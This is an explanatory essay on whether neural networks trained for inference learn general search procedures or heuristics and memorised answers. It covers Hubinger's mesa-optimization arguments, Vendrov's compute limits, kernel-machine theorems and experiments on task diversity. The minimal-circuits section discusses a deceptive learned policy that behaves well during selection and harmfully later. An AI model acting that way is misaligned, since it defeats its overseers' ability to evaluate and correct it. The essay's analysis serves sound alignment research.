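In the worked example, p rises until it has used up all of P. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that p has some maximum, because a trained model has limited computation available when it runs. Suppose the maximum is 20 bits. Reaching it uses 2,000 training bits and leaves 8,000 for tuning. With 200 instances, each one gets 40 bits from tuning and 20 at run time, for a total of 60, compared with 50 from tuning alone. Run-time optimization still helps, but it contributes fewer bits per instance than tuning until N passes 400. Such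 a network might look mostly like a collection of heuristics with a short search attached.

Inference tasks also have a limit on useful bits, because no output is better than the exact posterior. If 30 bits are enough for a good approximation, tuning alone can supply them for up to 333 instances, although the formula predicts a switch to run-time optimization at 100. The size of P does matter here, since with ten times as much training, tuning is enough for up to 3,333 instances. *Modeling risks from learned optimization*, a post from a project that maps arguments about AI risk, raises a similar objection, that training may be efficient enough for advanced AI to consist of many algorithms, each highly tuned to its own domain.

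### Effort without compression

The effort argument applies even without a preference for short programs. Even if a network could store any number of answers with no penalty on its size, tuning it for a million instances that share nothing would still take a million instances' worth of training. A general solution may take less training to reach.

The two arguments can lead to opposite conclusions. For the single long maze, compression favors a general path-finding algorithm. In the effort model, N is 1 for this maze, so a bit of optimization at run time is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than a bit of optimization in training. If it takes more, a list of turns is better.

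Nguyen and Reddy found that learning speed alone decided whether a network memorized or copied. They gave each item a random label, so knowing one label didn't help with another, and the network could either memorize the labels or learn to copy them from the list in its input. The memorizing part of the network had room for every label in the range they tested, up to 50,000 items. But memorizing took longer with more items. The time grew roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7, so a hundred times as many items took about 25 times as long. With enough items, the network learned to copy first, which left little error to drive further memorization. When they penalized large weights more heavily in the copying part of the network than in the memorizing part, continued training slowly replaced copying with memorization.

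Later accounts sometimes mix the compression argument with the effort argument. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists compression and environmental diversity as separate pressures toward mesa-optimization. But its reason for the second, that encoding a policy directly for varied environments would take "exponentially more parameters", is also about description length. *Modeling risks from learned optimization* treats the efficiency of search separately from the biases of the training method. The distinction matters because a finding that networks prefer simple functions bears on the compression argument, while measurements of how fast networks learn different solutions bear on the effort argument.

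### Restricting the tasks

Because of the effect of variety, Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping the tasks that AI systems train on highly restricted. Developers could build many separate AI services that together match the abilities of one general system, an approach they suggest might remain competitive. The inference networks of Reuter and colleagues already follow this pattern, with a separate network for each statistical model and prior. In the effort model, restriction lowers N only at the level where it applies, so a network for a single prior can still receive a new dataset at every training step. Restriction would also leave the pressure from compression in place, as the single maze shows.

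Learning tasks separately may take more training steps than learning them together. Kim and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each of six tasks. Four left their plateaus after a combined 96,200 steps, and the other two were still stuck after a million steps each. A single transformer trained on all six tasks had left every plateau by step 3,200.

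## What limits on time and depth do to the argument

The enumerating program wins on description length because that measure ignores computation. A trained network, however, has to answer within a fixed amount of computation. Ivan Vendrov objected to the compression argument on these grounds in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is sorted. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average to sort 20 items.

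Vendrov suspects that people expect search inside networks because programmers write search algorithms. A programmer's time costs more than a computer's, so human code tends to be short, and the shortest exact solution is usually a search with a simple objective. Gradient descent works under other constraints. In his illustration, the network has 100 kilobytes of working memory and at most 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiply-and-add operations each. Evaluating each candidate uses operations and memory that could go to a better direct policy. He thinks training might well produce a loose collection of heuristics instead. By "search" he means comparing candidates, a narrower definition than some of his critics use.

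### What fits in five billion operations

Vendrov's budget comes to 5 billion operations per answer. With five variables, that allows about 170,000 operations for each of the 29,281 causal graphs, which is plenty. Brute force becomes infeasible at seven variables, where there are 1.14 billion graphs. That leaves about four operations for each, and adding up a score with one term per variable already takes six. With ten variables there are 4.2 × 10^18 graphs, or 840 million for every operation.

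Eaton and Murphy's exact method scores only 5,120 sets of direct causes for ten variables. The budget allows about a million operations per set, and the scores fit in memory at four bytes each. For twenty variables, the method has 10.5 million sets to score, and the scores alone would fill 42 megabytes, far more than the 100 kilobytes available. So as the number of variables grows, searching over whole graphs exceeds the budget well before searching over sets of direct causes does.

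Vendrov makes a similar concession for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. No shortcut exists there, so search carries little or no penalty, and a preference for simplicity could lead training to favor search.

### Charging for time

A measure that charges for running time makes the comparison more exact. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the definition of one introduced by Leonid Levin:

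Kt(x) = the minimum, over programs p and times t, of |p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉, where p outputs x within t steps.

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits, so doubling the running time adds as much to the total as one extra bit of code. Levin and Ray Solomonoff showed that a universal solver, which in effect tries all programs, finds a solution in at most 2^ℓ × T steps if some program of length ℓ finds it in T steps. The logarithm of this bound is ℓ + log₂ T, the quantity that Kt minimizes, which gives the logarithm in Kt a natural interpretation. Achille and Soatto (2025) build their theory on this bound in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) notes that Kt also has the advantage of being computable, unlike ordinary description length.

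The table below applies the same penalty to the programs for the Boolean example with four inputs and eight labels. It also includes a program that stores the prior weight of each of the 65,536 functions in 8 bits and only has to score them. The step counts are rough.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps per dataset | Length + log₂ steps | Fits in 5 billion steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the more common label | 400 | 8 | 403 | yes |
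| Enumerate, working out the prior each time | 3,200 | 4.3 billion | 3,232 | barely |
| Enumerate, with the prior stored | 525,488 | 524,288 | 525,507 | yes |
| Table of answers | 26,357,760 | 22 | 26,357,765 | yes |

Levin's time penalty leaves the order unchanged. Among the three programs that give the right answer, enumeration from scratch still comes first, because 4.3 billion steps add only 32 bits. The penalty is also weak for graphs. On ten variables, going from 4.2 × 10^18 graphs to 5,120 sets of causes saves about 50 bits, or six bytes, and Eaton and Murphy's method surely takes more extra code than that. At 21 variables, with about 10^80 graphs, the saving is still only some 30 bytes. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* describes a continuum of measures that weight length and log running time differently. If the faster method needs 2,000 extra bits of code, log running time would need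 40 times the weight it has in Kt before the order reversed at ten variables.

Vendrov's network has a hard limit on time rather than a penalty that grows with it. Lu and Oliveira write the corresponding measure as K^t, the length of the shortest program that finishes within a fixed time t. The resource-limited measure of Shaw and colleagues is of this type. A program that exceeds the limit is excluded however short it is, and one that finishes in time is judged only on its length. With five Boolean inputs and 16 of the 32 labels given, enumeration from scratch may have to combine 1.8 × 10^19 pairs of functions. Even with the prior stored, checking 4.3 billion functions against 16 labels takes 69 billion steps. The table of answers would also be too large, at 79 terabytes. Heuristics fit, and a cleverer exact procedure might too. A search over only the million functions with the shortest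 formulas would also fit, at 16 million steps, but it would fail on datasets that only longer formulas explain. So a hard limit can exclude both the table and the full search, leaving heuristics and partial search as the alternatives.

The limit also favors computing in advance. The program with the stored prior does most of its computation beforehand, which makes it 160 times longer and 8,000 times faster. Achille and Soatto prove a general version of this trade for tasks where a checker can recognize a correct answer. Without a penalty on time, brute force solves every such task and there is nothing to learn. A system that does optimize time must get at least log₂ of its speed-up, in bits, from past data. A posterior has no such checker, so the theorem applies only loosely here, but it suggests that cutting 4.2 × 10^18 steps to 5 billion would take about 30 bits per answer. Time pressure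 thus rewards stored knowledge, which can guide a search as well as replace it.

### Minimal circuits

Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of Vendrov's objection. They expected that penalizing running time would make training work out heuristics in advance instead of leaving the optimization to the trained model. This led them to conjecture, speculatively by their own account, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates with no loops. Its size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output.

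Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asks a narrower question, whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a reasoner with goals of its own that predicts well only because doing so serves those goals. Christiano suspected it could not, because if a daemon does complicated reasoning about whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and simply predict well. This is hard to prove. The natural proof would give a procedure for turning any daemon into the smaller circuit, but no efficient procedure can do that if the daemon's workings are cryptographically scrambled. Even if Christiano is right, the smaller circuit would lack only the daemon's motives. It would still do whatever computation solves the problem, which could include a search over hypotheses.

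Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives a conditional answer. It assumes that for some set of tasks the smallest circuit works by machine learning, meaning that it searches for a good policy for the task at hand and then runs it. It also assumes that on one of these tasks the policy the circuit finds is deceptive, behaving well under selection and harmfully later. Hubinger merges the set into a single task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random and stays with it. The smallest circuit for the merged task is the smallest circuit for the set, so there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

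A reader pointed out that the proof never uses the assumption about search or any property of deception, so it would work for any behavior. The construction shows that a problem about many tasks can be restated as a problem about one, and the case for search rests entirely on the assumption. Another reader doubted that assumption, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the direct program. The smallest circuit isn't limited by what people know, so it could hold ready-made policies and a few tests to choose between them. Hubinger replied that a stored table needs more gates for every added problem while a learning algorithm does not, and that something like gradient descent would be hard to improve on for finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function. The reader agreed that a table would do worse on an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected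 a combination of very good heuristics to do best.

Amortized inference is the kind of task Hubinger's premise describes, since the circuit receives a dataset and has to work out an answer specific to it. Linear regression has a closed formula, so a small circuit doesn't need to compare candidates. It is unknown whether the same holds for logistic regression or causal graphs. Asked how his post related to Hubinger's, Vendrov replied that he rejected the premise for modern tasks and architectures. He added that gradient descent doesn't look for minimal circuits, because it holds time and memory fixed.

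### What fixed-depth networks learn

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it has to compress a long step-by-step computation into a few stages. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) study how far this compression can go for finite automata, machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states. Simulating an automaton directly takes one layer per symbol. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can always do it with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length, by combining neighboring transitions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that 1,024 steps take ten rounds. Many automata need only a constant number of layers. For instance, a single layer can tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones by counting them all at once and checking the remainder.

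In their experiments, ordinary training found such shortcuts for a wide variety of automata. But the shortcuts did poorly on inputs unlike the training data, including sequences of new lengths, where a step-by-step method would keep going. A depth limit therefore doesn't force a network to rely on stored answers, but the general procedure it learns may work only on the range of inputs that training covered.

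Search through a graph is a closer test. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next step on a path from a start to a goal in a directed graph without loops. In most randomly generated graphs, the goal is one or two steps away, and a model trained on 883 million of these did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. A model trained on graphs built to defeat heuristics, with every search distance equally common, was nearly perfect, even on distances it had not seen. One trained on distances up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

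Saparov and colleagues reconstructed how the successful models worked by altering their internal signals one at a time. Each position in the network stores the set of points reachable from one point of the graph, and each layer merges these sets, so the reach can grow exponentially with the number of layers. This can reasonably be called a search in which the candidates are the possible next steps and the criterion is whether a step leads to the goal. However, the network computes reachability for every point in parallel, without following a route and backtracking. As the graphs grew, models learned the method less reliably, and adding parameters did not help.

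Some failures of this kind may come from training examples that exceed what the network can compute. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) analyzed a simplified transformer that has to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. They prove that a model with L layers can do this exactly for graphs of diameter up to 3^L, where the diameter is the largest number of steps needed to get from one point to another by the shortest path. During training, graphs within this limit pushed the model toward the exact algorithm, while graphs beyond it favored a heuristic that counts each point's connections. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs beyond the limit from the training data, both the simplified and the standard transformer learned the algorithm.

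Hubinger and colleagues expected more varied tasks to favor general methods, but variety that included problems too deep for the network favored the heuristic. This sharpens Vendrov's objection, because whether the budget is large enough depends on the problems in training. A network trained only on small graphs might learn a general method for ten-variable graphs, but the same network might not learn it if half its training graphs had a hundred variables.

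### The cost of answering in one pass

Amortized inference also loses accuracy by answering in a single pass, and researchers have measured how much. The measurements come from variational autoencoders, in which one network, the encoder, looks at an image and outputs an approximate posterior over hidden variables that could have generated it. The approximation has to come from a limited family, such as Gaussians. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the total error, called the inference gap, into two parts:

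KL(q‖p) = KL(q\*‖p) + [KL(q‖p) − KL(q\*‖p)]

Here p is the true posterior for one image, q is the encoder's output, and q\* is the best member of the family for that image. The first term, the *approximation gap*, is the error due to the family's limits. The bracket, the *amortization gap*, is the error added by using one network for every image instead of optimizing for each separately. If the general's true probability of defection is 0.7 and a network that can output any probability outputs 0.9, the entire error is an amortization gap.

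Cremer and colleagues, in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), found that the two gaps each made up nearly half of the error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The amortization gap was the larger of the two on the harder Fashion-MNIST images, and by a wide margin on CIFAR's color photographs. Computation at run time could therefore improve the answers, and other researchers have used it to optimize the encoder's guess further for each data point. In Cremer and colleagues' experiments, a larger encoder also reduced the error, mainly by shrinking the amortization gap. Extra computation therefore helped both as refinement and as a bigger direct network, the two options Vendrov says training chooses between. However, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly flexible encoder generalizes worse.

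### Cheaper searches

John Wentworth, another writer on AI alignment, replied to Vendrov that efficient search looks nothing like checking candidates one by one. Good searches use heuristics, and Wentworth argued that a network could generate them by a general method called relaxation, which drops some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier version, and uses that solution as a guide to the original. In a maze, ignoring the walls turns the shortest path into a straight line. The A\* algorithm uses the length of that line as its heuristic, exploring first the squares where the distance already walked plus the straight-line distance to the exit is smallest. If the exit is 50 squares due east across open ground, breadth-first search visits about 5,000 squares, while A\* can go straight there, though walls narrow this advantage.

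Relaxation also applies to causal graphs. If the graph's score splits into one term per variable, dropping the ban on loops lets the network choose each variable's direct causes separately, which for ten variables means checking 5,120 candidate sets of causes in total. The result may contain loops, but no loop-free graph can score higher, so a search can use it to discard partial graphs that can't lead to the best one. This helps find the single best graph, but a posterior also needs the combined weight of all the others, which a method that ignores them doesn't provide.

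Wentworth added two reasons why training might favor such a search. Heuristics tend to depend on the environment rather than the goal, so one stored set serves many goals. A search can also call itself on parts of a problem, as when someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle first finds a route to Sacramento. One general routine takes less space than a separate one for each part. In a caveat to his post, Vendrov wrote that these arguments had moved him substantially toward expecting searches like A\* inside networks, despite their overhead. But he limited the second argument to recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. A standard transformer can't call an earlier layer again, so each level of the recursion would need its own copy of the routine. Vendrov still thought the original compression argument was wrong for current machine learning.

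### Adding steps

Written reasoning, like recurrence, is a way around a fixed depth. A language model that writes out intermediate steps runs its whole stack of layers once for each token, or word fragment, and can read what it has already written. Hubinger and colleagues had expected the ability to save and recall results to favor mesa-optimizers, because it loosens the limit on computing time. With a thousand tokens of reasoning, Vendrov's 5 billion operations become 5 trillion. That is still one operation for every 840,000 graphs on ten variables, so longer reasoning doesn't make brute force practical, but it leaves much more room for a search that reuses partial results.

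Liu and colleagues found that training a transformer to write down intermediate states easily steered it to the step-by-step solution instead of the brittle shortcut. Saparov and colleagues had less success with graph search. In one format, their models wrote out a depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then backs up. In the other, the models alternated between selecting a known fact and drawing the next conclusion from it. Both formats were easier to learn and needed only a constant number of layers, but the models still struggled as the graphs grew. The obstacle was learning to do the search. Saparov and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer writing out its steps can simulate any Turing machine, but not that training would find the weights to do it.

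## Kernel and interpolation accounts of trained networks

Vendrov and his critics disagree about which algorithm training produces, but they all assume that it produces one. Domingos (2020) argues in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that a trained network instead memorizes its training examples and answers a new input according to its similarity to them. If that were a complete description, a network trained for inference would contain no search or other general procedure, only an approximate record of its training datasets.

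### Prediction by similarity

A *kernel machine* predicts by comparing a new input x with the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b.

The *kernel* K measures how similar two inputs are, and training determines the weights a₁, …, aₙ and the constant b. Suppose the kernel is 1 for identical inputs and halves with every unit of distance, and the training inputs 0 and 10 have weights 3 and −1. For x = 1 the prediction is 1.5 − 0.002 + b, and the nearby example contributes almost all of the difference from b. For x = 30 both similarities are below a millionth, so the machine outputs almost exactly b. With a kernel like this one, predictions far from the training data are not useful.

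### Adding up gradient overlap

Domingos's proof follows the effect of each training example on the output for a query x.

1. Gradient descent moves the weights to reduce the loss on training example i. The push is along the gradient at xᵢ, the direction in which a change of weights raises the output for xᵢ fastest. Its strength rᵢ is the rate at which the loss would fall if that output rose.
2. The same push also changes the output for x. For a tiny step, the change is proportional to rᵢ times the overlap (the dot product) of the gradients at x and xᵢ. If the two gradients are perpendicular, example i has no effect on x.
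3. Adding up the pushes from all examples over the whole of training gives the final output:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ rᵢ(t) gₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

where f₀ is the untrained model and gₜ(x, xᵢ) is the gradient overlap at time t. Domingos defines the *path kernel* K(x, xᵢ) as the integral of gₜ(x, xᵢ) over the training path. If aᵢ is the average of rᵢ over that path, weighted by the overlap, the formula becomes Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b, with b = f₀(x). It is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps.

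For example, a model with one weight outputs w times x, starts at w = 0, and trains on two examples, x = 1 with answer 2 and x = 2 with answer 4. The gradient of its output with respect to w is x, so the overlap between two inputs is their product. With half the squared error as the loss, the pushes add up to 0.4 for the first example and 0.8 for the second. For the query x = 10, the overlaps are 10 and 20, so the prediction is 0.4 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 20. This is correct for the rule "multiply by 2", even though x = 10 is well outside the training range.

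Domingos concludes from the theorem that the weights of a deep network are a superposition of its training examples, and that running the network matches a query against all of them at once. On this view, deep learning does not discover new representations of the data, though most researchers believe it does, and its brittleness far from the training examples is expected of a kernel method. But Domingos notes that the path kernel measures similarity in gradient space, where inputs that are otherwise far apart can be close, as the peaks of a sine wave are.

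### Weights that change with the query

An ordinary kernel machine uses the same weights a₁, …, aₙ for every query. In Domingos's formula they depend on the query x, because the average that defines aᵢ uses the overlap with x, and b depends on x too. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark after the proof. It is a serious limitation because a sum with query-dependent weights can reproduce any function f, even with a single training example, if that example's weight is f(x)/K(x, x₁) and the kernel is never zero. Domingos's weights are not arbitrary, since the training path determines them, but we can learn little about the network from the form of the equation alone.

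Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, stop before the averaging. At each instant of training, the rate of change of the network's output is exactly a kernel machine whose weights rᵢ do not depend on the query. The trained network is the accumulated result of many such machines, each with its own kernel. They also extend the theorem to steps of ordinary size, with an error that depends on the sum of the squared step sizes.

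*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes that error. During each training step, the weights move in a straight line determined by the gradients at the training examples, which stay fixed throughout the step. The gradient at the query changes as the weights move, so Bell and colleagues average it over the step. This represents the trained network exactly as a sum of kernel machines, one per step. On the MNIST digits, a version that evaluated the query's gradient once per step, as earlier approximations did, failed to match the network closely, but a version with 200 evaluations per step matched it.

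The sum reduces to a single ordinary kernel machine if the strengths rᵢ never change and the untrained network gives the same output for every input. Bell and colleagues show that the first condition holds for the standard classification loss if the final conversion to log-probabilities counts as part of the network. The loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, so rᵢ is always 1. They meet the second condition by setting the untrained network's last layer to zero.

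This answers the objection about the weights, but it moves everything the network has learned into the kernel. In the experiments, the kernel did not follow ordinary distance, and on a toy problem the model stayed confident far from its training data. An unrestricted kernel can encode any computation. For any function f, the product f(x)f(x′) is a valid kernel, and a machine with this kernel, one training example x₁ and the weight 1/f(x₁) outputs exactly f(x). Even a program that computes a posterior probability by enumerating every hypothesis is a kernel machine in this sense, so showing that a network has the kernel form rules out an algorithm only if the kernel is restricted.

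### Infinitely wide networks

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) study the gradient overlap at a single moment of training, which they call the neural tangent kernel. In a real network, this kernel is random at the start and changes during training. They prove that in the limit of infinite width, the kernel of a fully connected network is fixed at the start by the depth, the type of unit and the scale of the initial weights alone, and stays constant during training. Such a network is an ordinary kernel method whose measure of similarity is set before it sees any data.

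A fixed kernel seriously limits what a model can learn from a given number of examples. Suppose each input has 20 binary digits, and the answer is +1 or −1 depending on whether an unknown subset of the digits contains an even or odd number of ones. There are 1,048,576 possible subsets, and the answers for any two of them are uncorrelated over all inputs. With 10,000 training examples, a fixed kernel can only combine 10,000 functions, none of which depend on the answers. Averaged over the possible subsets, even the best combination captures at most about one percent of the variation in the answers. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) describes another limit, in which kernel regression trained by gradient descent behaves like a linear model.

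Networks of ordinary width can avoid these limits through *feature learning*, in which training changes what the hidden layers compute. The kernel then changes too, and comes to depend on the answers in the training data. Jacot and colleagues show that infinite width prevents this because each hidden unit changes less as its layer widens, although the many small changes together still affect the output.

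Courtois and colleagues studied the kernel of a small trained network. Each input had 64 digits, exactly two of them ones, and the network had to decide whether position 32 lay between the two ones. Two inputs equally far from a third can have different answers, so distance in the input space doesn't help. After training, the kernel's features separated the inputs into three groups: both ones to the left of the center, both to the right, or one on each side. The network, trained by plain gradient descent on 1,024 examples, gave the right answer for all 2,016 possible inputs. Courtois and colleagues take this to mean that it had reached an optimal algorithm, but training covered about half of the inputs, and good interpolation could also produce correct outputs.

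### Dense fitting

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein reach a similar view from neuroscience, without relying on the kernel theorem. Their *Direct-fit to nature* (2020) proposes that brains and artificial networks both use a very large number of parameters to fit a dense sample of the world. On this account, both handle new cases by interpolation, using simple local operations such as averaging over similar cases, without learning the rule that generated the data.

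Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range as well as the true formula did, but failed between 5 and 15 and between −15 and −5. When they replaced the curve outside the original range with a random walk and trained on the whole range, the same network fitted that too, whereas the sine formula would have failed. They therefore argue that extrapolation matters less as training covers more of the world. Their main practical example is a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It recognizes people it has never seen, which they attribute to the density of training faces around any new face.

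Hasson and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on dense coverage and a stable world, and that current models fall short on some high-level cognitive tasks.

### Is a new case ever between the old ones?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a stricter definition of interpolation, in which a new point must lie in the *convex hull* of the training points, the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point almost never falls in the hull when d is large, unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, or 11 trillion for d = 100. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already explained that this happens because most of the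 volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its boundary.

One reply is that interpolation happens in the space of features that a network learns, and Balestriero and colleagues tested this too. They used random subsets of the 512 internal features of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and measured how many test images fell within the convex hull of the roughly one million training images. The share was 90 percent with 10 features, 26 percent with 20 and 1 percent with 30.

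However, a point outside the hull can still be close to the training data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that test images lie outside the hull to a significant but limited extent. On a circle, no point lies in the hull of other points on the same circle, however many there are, yet a function that varies smoothly around the circle is easy to estimate from neighbors on either side. In simulations, Balestriero and colleagues likewise find that hull membership depends on the dimension of the flat space that contains the data, not on the number of variables that generate the data. They conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model generalizes.

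Their result refutes the claim that networks succeed because new cases are weighted averages of old ones. The direct-fit thesis is unaffected because it requires only smoothness between neighboring cases. But its defenders have to say in advance which cases count as neighbors, because otherwise every success will count as interpolation.

### When each example is a whole dataset

Each training example for an inference network is an entire dataset, usually with a query. Domingos allows training examples to be "arbitrary structures", so the theorem covers this case. It implies that the network's answer for a new dataset is a weighted sum of that dataset's similarities to the training datasets.

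Interpolating between those datasets would mean covering a very large space. A dataset of 50 observations, each with ten features and an outcome, contains 550 numbers. By the formula for the ball, a new dataset would usually lie outside the convex hull of the training datasets unless there were about 10^80 of them. Real datasets are not uniform points in a ball, so this figure shows only how far simulated training is from filling such a space densely. Interpolation is much more feasible if the datasets differ in only one or two underlying quantities.

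Hasson and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next 100 values of a sine wave from the previous 100. The training waves had frequencies from 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, excluding exactly 3 and 4. The network correctly continued waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6. A general procedure would have worked at any frequency, because each value in an evenly sampled sine wave equals the previous value times a constant c, minus the value before that. Any three successive values with a nonzero middle one are enough to calculate c. The network evidently learned something that worked only within the range of frequencies in its training data.

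A network can also compare the query with the examples in its current input. The exact answer for linear regression can be computed this way. Suppose a dataset has y = 2 at x = 1 and y = 4 at x = 2, with noise variance 1 and the same prior on the slope as in the earlier regression example. The posterior mean of the slope is 10/6, so the prediction for x = 3 is 5. Multiplying each y by the similarity between its x and the query (here, the product of the two) and dividing the sum by 6 gives the same prediction: (2 × 3 + 4 × 6)/6 = 5. This is a kernel machine whose stored examples are the contents of the input. It works for any slope, because a new dataset replaces the stored examples without changing the network's weights.

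Like the regression formula, comparison within the input is a general procedure but not a search over hypotheses. It can fail. If the hidden function returns 1 when the input has an odd number of ones, changing any digit reverses the answer, so copying the label of the nearest example gives the wrong answer whenever that example differs in one digit.

A network can be a kernel machine over its training datasets and still run a general procedure on a dataset that looks nothing like them. A toy network with one adjustable weight v shows this. It accepts datasets with observations at x = 1 and x = 2, and predicts v × x × (y₁ + 2y₂) for a query x. Training starts from v = 0 and uses only the dataset above, with 5 as the target for x = 3. The output is 30v, so training ends at v = 1/6, which gives the exact posterior mean for every dataset of this shape. If the new observations are −200 and −400,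 the network predicts −500 for x = 3, as the regression formula does. The kernel form gives the same number by multiplying the training dataset's accumulated coefficient, 1/180, by the gradient overlap of the two datasets, 30 × (−3,000). The toy network's design already contained the procedure, and training had only to find one number, so the example doesn't show that training tends to find general procedures.

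Which kind of comparison a real network uses is an empirical question. Nguyen and Reddy's copying networks made comparisons within the input once they had enough items to learn. Transformers trained on varied tasks can outperform even a smoothed version of the memorizing predictor, which spreads some probability to tasks near the training tasks.

### Dependence on data and the computation that runs

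The kernel equations describe how the final outputs depend on the training data, not what the network computes when it answers. To evaluate their formula, Bell and colleagues had to save and reload the weights from every training step, compute a gradient for every training example at each step, and follow the query's gradient along the training path. The trained network answers with a single pass through its layers, using only the final weights. Domingos's own remark that storage and matching time do not depend on the number of examples also supports this distinction. In the one-weight model, for example, the formula adds up similarities to two examples, while the model multiplies its input by 2.

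Courtois and colleagues nevertheless side with Domingos, based on experiments in which networks filled in shapes from their outlines. For a single row of pixels, the exact method marks each pixel by whether the number of edge points so far is odd or even. They trained a network with a structure suited to this method on 10,000 rows of 128 pixels, each with 10 edge points. It learned a solution that also worked on rows with 20 edge points, with an error of 10^−7. After a slight change to the structure, training did not converge. A version with extra layers learned a nearly correct solution, with an error of about 10^−3 on rows with 10 edge points and 10^−2 on rows with 20. On whole images, a standard image network reached 99.8 percent overlap with the correct shapes, but only 51 percent on one shape more complicated than those in training.

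They conclude that a network learns only by similarity and that nothing guarantees it will extrapolate. The experiments support the second claim. But Domingos's theorem applies to every architecture trained by plain gradient descent, so it cannot explain why one architecture learned the exact method and a slightly different one did not. It also doesn't cover the image network, because Courtois and colleagues have no version of the theorem for the more elaborate optimizer used to train it.

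## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

Researchers can test whether a network has stored its training tasks or learned a general procedure by training networks on different numbers of tasks and comparing their answers with those of the memorizing predictor, which knows only the training tasks, and the generalizing predictor. The two predictors give different answers on new tasks, so a network's answers to those tasks show which predictor it resembles. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran this test on linear regression, where both predictors have exact formulas.

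### Regression with a fixed set of tasks

In this experiment, a task is a set of eight slopes, one for each of eight features. Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks from a standard normal distribution before training and trained only on those. For each training sequence, they picked one of the M tasks and generated 16 examples. Each example had eight random features and an outcome, which was the sum of the features times their slopes, plus noise with variance 0.25. The transformer had to predict each outcome from the examples before it. The features and noise were new for every sequence, so no dataset repeated, even when M was 1. A standard run had 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences.

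Let wᵢ be the i-th stored set of slopes, and let xⱼ and yⱼ be the features and outcome of the j-th example. The memorizing predictor scores every stored task by how well it fits the examples so far, then averages the stored slopes using the scores as weights:

sᵢ = exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²), ŵ = Σᵢ sᵢwᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ.

This is Bayes's rule with an equal prior probability for each of the M tasks. Raventós and colleagues call it dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. No predictor has a lower average penalty on the training tasks.

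The generalizing predictor is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Each row of X holds the features of one example, y lists the outcomes, and I is the identity matrix. This is the eight-feature version of Σxy / (Σx² + σ²), and no predictor does better on average on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

Suppose the inputs have one feature, the stored slopes are −1, 0.5 and 2, and a new task has a slope of 1. After one example with x = 1 and y = 1, the memorizing predictor estimates the slope at 0.77 and ridge regression at 0.80. After sixteen such examples, ridge regression's estimate is 0.98, but the memorizing predictor's is 0.50, the nearest stored slope, and more examples only increase the weight it gives to that wrong slope.

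### The switch to ridge regression

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched the memorizing predictor's, which is low on training tasks and high on new ones. With more training tasks, the transformer came closer to ridge regression on both training and new tasks, and it did much better than the memorizing predictor on new ones.

This gradual change might only mean that more tasks take more training to memorize. If so, more training on the same tasks should move a network toward the memorizing predictor. Raventós and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of tasks fixed and training on two and four times as many sequences. The extra training moved the network toward the memorizing predictor for up to roughly 2^14 = 16,384 tasks. From 2^15 = 32,768 tasks on, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks. The switch occurred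 at the same number of tasks when they doubled the number of training steps and kept the number of sequences per step the same.

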